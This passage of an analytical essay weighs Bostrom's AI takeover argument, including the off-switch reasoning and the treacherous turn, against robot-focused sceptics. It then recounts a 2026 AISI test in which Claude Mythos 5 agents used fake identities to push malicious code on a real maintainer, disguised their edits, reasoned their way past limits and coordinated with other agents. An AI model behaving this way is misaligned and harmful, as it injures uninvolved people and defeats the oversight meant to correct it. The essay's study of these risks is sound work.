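Philosophers still dispute that conclusion. But even if Searle was right, the man's answers are perfect, so his lack of understanding doesn't limit his performance. Aylett and Vargas argue that chatbots will get things badly wrong because they don't understand language. For that argument to work, "understanding" has to mean something that affects performance and can be tested, such as applying an idea correctly in an unfamiliar case. Models have become much better at this, though GPT-6 Astra's mistake with its own experiment is a fair example of failure.

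A forecast of danger depends on what an agent can do. If an agent can empty a bank account, the owner loses the money whether or not the agent understands what money is. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more welcome example. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how it appeared as computer code with a four-page note and no paper. The checkers could establish that it was correct without settling whether Claude understood it.

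Performance has to include reliability, however, so the errors matter. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan. The plan will succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Agents that catch and correct their own mistakes can do better, which is why the second agent in the Remote Labor Index tests was useful. It is also why Fable's failure to notice what was wrong with its Auden course still supports Aylett's case.

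## Takeover without a robot body: Bostrom's argument and Aylett's answer that people are responsible

Bostrom's argument that AI could take over does not depend on robots. He set it out in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He says in an interview with the Oxford Martin School that "it is not in the body that the danger lies" but in the mind a future machine may have.

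### Bostrom's premises

Bostrom starts from the premise that superintelligence is possible. Human brains are physical systems, and there is no reason to think evolution has already produced the cleverest possible mind. He doesn't say when a machine might overtake people. In the interview he cites his own survey of AI experts, in which the median answer was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by the middle of this century, and adds that it could come much sooner or much later.

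He then argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to reach goals, and this skill doesn't determine what the goals are. For example, a chess program still plays to win as it gets stronger.

Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with nearly any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of intermediate goals includes survival, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. His best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it expects to make a million if it is left on, but there is a 10% chance that someone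 will switch it off before it starts. Disabling the switch would then gain it 100,000 paperclips on average. Even if the machine has no fear of death or dislike of people, it should disable the switch as long as doing so reduces its output by less than that.

The last premise is that a large enough lead could give one system control of the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. He expresses the speed at which a system improves as dI/dt = O/R, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the skilled effort put into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve. If human researchers supply a constant effort and *R* stays the same, intelligence rises at a constant rate. If the system does the research itself instead, *O* rises along with *I*, so growth is exponential and a lead of a few months could become enormous.

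The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls this "decorative rather than quantitative mathematics". He has a point, because nobody knows how to measure *O* or *R*, and *R* might rise as fast as *O*. The equation gives the conditions under which one system would get far ahead of the others, but it doesn't show that those conditions hold.

Bostrom also warns that an AI system's good behaviour might not last. While the system is weak, it has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. That reason disappears once the system is strong enough to stop them.

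A system could do all this without malice or a robot army. It could break into computers, copy itself, acquire money, and pay or persuade people to do physical work. Bostrom shares Aylett's low opinion of films as a guide. He describes a "good-story bias" in which films need human heroes and an enemy with a fatal flaw, so no studio would make one where nothing unusual happens until everyone is suddenly dead. He considers something like that far more likely than a gunfight with robots.

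### Which premises Aylett's arguments touch

Aylett and Vargas don't mention Bostrom in their essay, so matching their arguments to his premises is a reconstruction. Most of their arguments bear on whether and when anyone could build a superintelligence. These include their point about narrow competence and their view that researchers have no idea how to make a robot with AGI. Aylett also told Tarter to forget "unrealistic speculations about so-called new species or superhuman abilities".

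Their arguments apply much less to what a superintelligence would do if someone built one. The limits of robot bodies would hold it back only if it had to do its own physical work. Their belief that machines have no morals fits the orthogonality thesis rather well, because a machine that can't be ethical won't become kinder by becoming cleverer. They could object to instrumental convergence on the grounds that machines can model emotions but can't feel them, and so don't want anything, but the paperclip machine needs only to calculate.

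Arriagada Bruneau objects that Aylett and Vargas's book dismisses the singularity too quickly. They discuss it near the end of a chapter on touch and handling, together with transhumanism, the idea that technology can transform people physically and mentally. They remark that the "bionic man" somehow always does seem to be "man", then return to artificial limbs, so readers have to look elsewhere for a fuller sceptical case. In their defence, the book is an introduction to robots, and building robots gives nobody special knowledge of minds that don't exist yet. That justifies a brief discussion, but it is also a reason not to be very confident.

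### Two fuller answers to Bostrom

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, argues that the idea of the singularity rests on a false picture of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on which machines are moving past animals towards people. He thinks there are many kinds of intelligence, and that AI systems are extremely good at a few and useless at the rest. For example, neither Boss, a self-driving car that won a major contest in 2007, nor the chess computer Deep Blue could do the other's task.

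Bundy accepted that AGI is possible in principle, but he had lived through too many waves of AI hype to expect it soon, and he thought common-sense reasoning was still a major obstacle. He worried more about machines that are too dumb, because people may trust them outside their competence, for example by relying on a medical program for a disease it has no information about.

His examples are dated, like Aylett's, now that one model can do many kinds of work. His forecast has held up better. He expected the areas where AI was dumb to get narrower without disappearing, which fairly describes the models of 2026. But this doesn't refute Bostrom. If there are many kinds of intelligence, a system wouldn't need all of them to be dangerous, and planning, hacking and persuasion might be enough.

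Wilks concentrates on the later steps. He asks why a superintelligence would keep the same final goal forever, when people change theirs as circumstances change and a species with fixed goals would probably die out. Bostrom answers that an agent would judge any change of goal by the goal it has now. A machine that wants to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it came to prefer stamps, so it has a reason to prevent that change. This answer works for a machine with one clear goal, but real AI systems may be messier, and Wilks could be right about them.

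He also asks why there would be only one superintelligence, since several might cooperate. Bostrom's claim depends on one system getting far ahead, though his book also covers futures with many. Even if several machines did cooperate with one another, they wouldn't necessarily cooperate with people.

Finally, Wilks complains that Bostrom never explains why a machine's values would be hostile. He says religious people have generally admired their creator, so a superintelligence might admire humanity. That may be true, but Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that is indifferent to people and has a use for resources they also use. Bostrom would welcome a machine that admired its makers, but he argues that nobody knows how to ensure we get one.

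Wilks's most useful observation is that Bostrom puts reasoning towards goals at the centre of AI, whereas by 2019 the field was mostly about learning from data. An LLM that learns from human writing may well pick up human values along with human knowledge. But developers have since turned LLMs into agents that pursue goals, so it matters how those agents behave when a goal is hard to reach.

### People are responsible

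Aylett's fourth claim is that people are responsible for what robots do. In Tarter's summary of their interview, robots are machines "made and controlled by man". Aylett and Vargas add that machines have no morals. Engineers can program a robot with ethical rules, but Aylett and Vargas don't think that following those rules makes the robot ethical. Arriagada Bruneau reports their conclusion that talk of robots having morals or rights shifts responsibility from the makers to the machine.

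The practical concern is that if a robot injures someone and everyone blames the robot, the company that sold it escapes responsibility. The robot has no money to pay damages, and prison wouldn't punish it.

Arriagada Bruneau's other main objection is that the book never explains why machines could not have morals. She also thinks the book is unfair to researchers who work directly on moral outcomes, such as how a self-driving car should behave. Wilks gives an example of why that work is hard to avoid. If a car can't help hitting someone, its software has to determine whom it hits, and a rule against killing won't settle that.

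The best reply is that Aylett and Vargas don't need to prove that machines can never be moral. Employees have morals, yet their employers are often liable for what they do at work, and the makers of a moral machine could be liable in the same way. The conclusion about blame would then stand, but the claim that "People have morals; and machines do not" would still lack support.

The fourth claim has a bigger weakness as an answer to fears of takeover, because people can be responsible for something they can't control. Someone who drops a cigarette in a dry forest is responsible for the fire but can't put it out. People could likewise be entirely to blame for an AI takeover that they can't stop. To rule one out, Aylett needs machines to be "controlled", the word used in Tarter's summary, and to stay controlled as they improve. Bostrom doubts that humanity has ever been in control of its future.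 He compares it to a school bus full of quarrelling children, speeding down a mountain road with nobody driving.

### The harms Aylett does fear

Aylett and Vargas accept that people may misuse their control. They write that the imaginary robots could become real if people let free-flying drones decide who is a terrorist and then kill that person. They regard cruise missiles as effectively robots, although the missiles don't yet choose their own targets, and they call automated lethal weapons "a definite threat".

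Bundy describes how such a weapon could cause a catastrophe without being clever. In 1983 the United States proposed a defence system, nicknamed Star Wars, in which satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles. It would have had to act within seconds, leaving no time for a person to decide. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reported a moonrise and a flock of geese as attacks, but a person had been there to stop any retaliation.

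Governments have not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with only a pledge to hold further discussions, which are meant to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement doesn't settle whether any rules would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. The quotation in the title is very close to Aylett's argument. The outcome also supports her emphasis on people, since governments are declining to limit what the machines may do.

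Hedgecock contrasts the book's reassurances with the alarm of Yoshua Bengio, who has demanded international regulation of these weapons. That is a little unfair, because Aylett and Vargas share Bengio's worry. Hedgecock's wider complaint, that they reassure readers only about the near future, is harder to answer. They could reply that in their essay's title they rule out an uprising only "any time soon", and that nobody can forecast AI decades ahead, as Bostrom himself admits. But then they leave open whether AI will ever take over, and their claim has to be revised as the machines improve.

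Aylett and Vargas's other worries don't require advanced AI. They welcome robots that support human carers but not robots that replace them, because machines cannot care. They also object to inflexible automated decisions that let organisations avoid responsibility, which they sum up as "the computer said No". In each case someone has chosen to hand a decision to a machine, and they want the public not to accept the machine as an excuse.

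### An agent that attacked real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a computer security puzzle in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

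In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same puzzle, and later agents found and used what it had left.

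Much of this supports Aylett, because blaming Claude alone would excuse the decisions people made. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards to find out the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the puzzle within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the case with incidents at AI companies and says the common failure was that the agents "weren't being monitored".

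But the people responsible were not in control. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI had not expected it to. AISI (2026) therefore also examined the incident as a failure of alignment. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack for AISI in a simulation. They added information to the agent's notes on its earlier work indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but even with 16 additions it carried on attacking in every trial. When the notes also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

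It often relied on bad reasoning. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated, and attacking a simulated maintainer would have been acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

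This is a small example of what Bostrom predicted. The agent's final goal was harmless, and it used deception as a means to that goal. It had no body, so it worked through software and tried to manipulate people. Anthropic found four similar incidents in other security tests, in which Claude had been told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it.

This was still a long way from takeover. Mythos 5 was trying to solve a puzzle and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. No agent tried to attack AISI's systems or break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it ran. Bostrom's argument requires a system that could prevail against all human opposition, but here a careful human maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm. However, AISI warns that the margin was sometimes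 narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are safer. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while the three later Anthropic models tried to in 1% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra tried to in 32%, though it usually said that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The later Anthropic models may have better values, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. There is no evidence that they were waiting for a better chance to misbehave, as Bostrom's treacherous machine would. But their good behaviour in a test they may have recognised is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.
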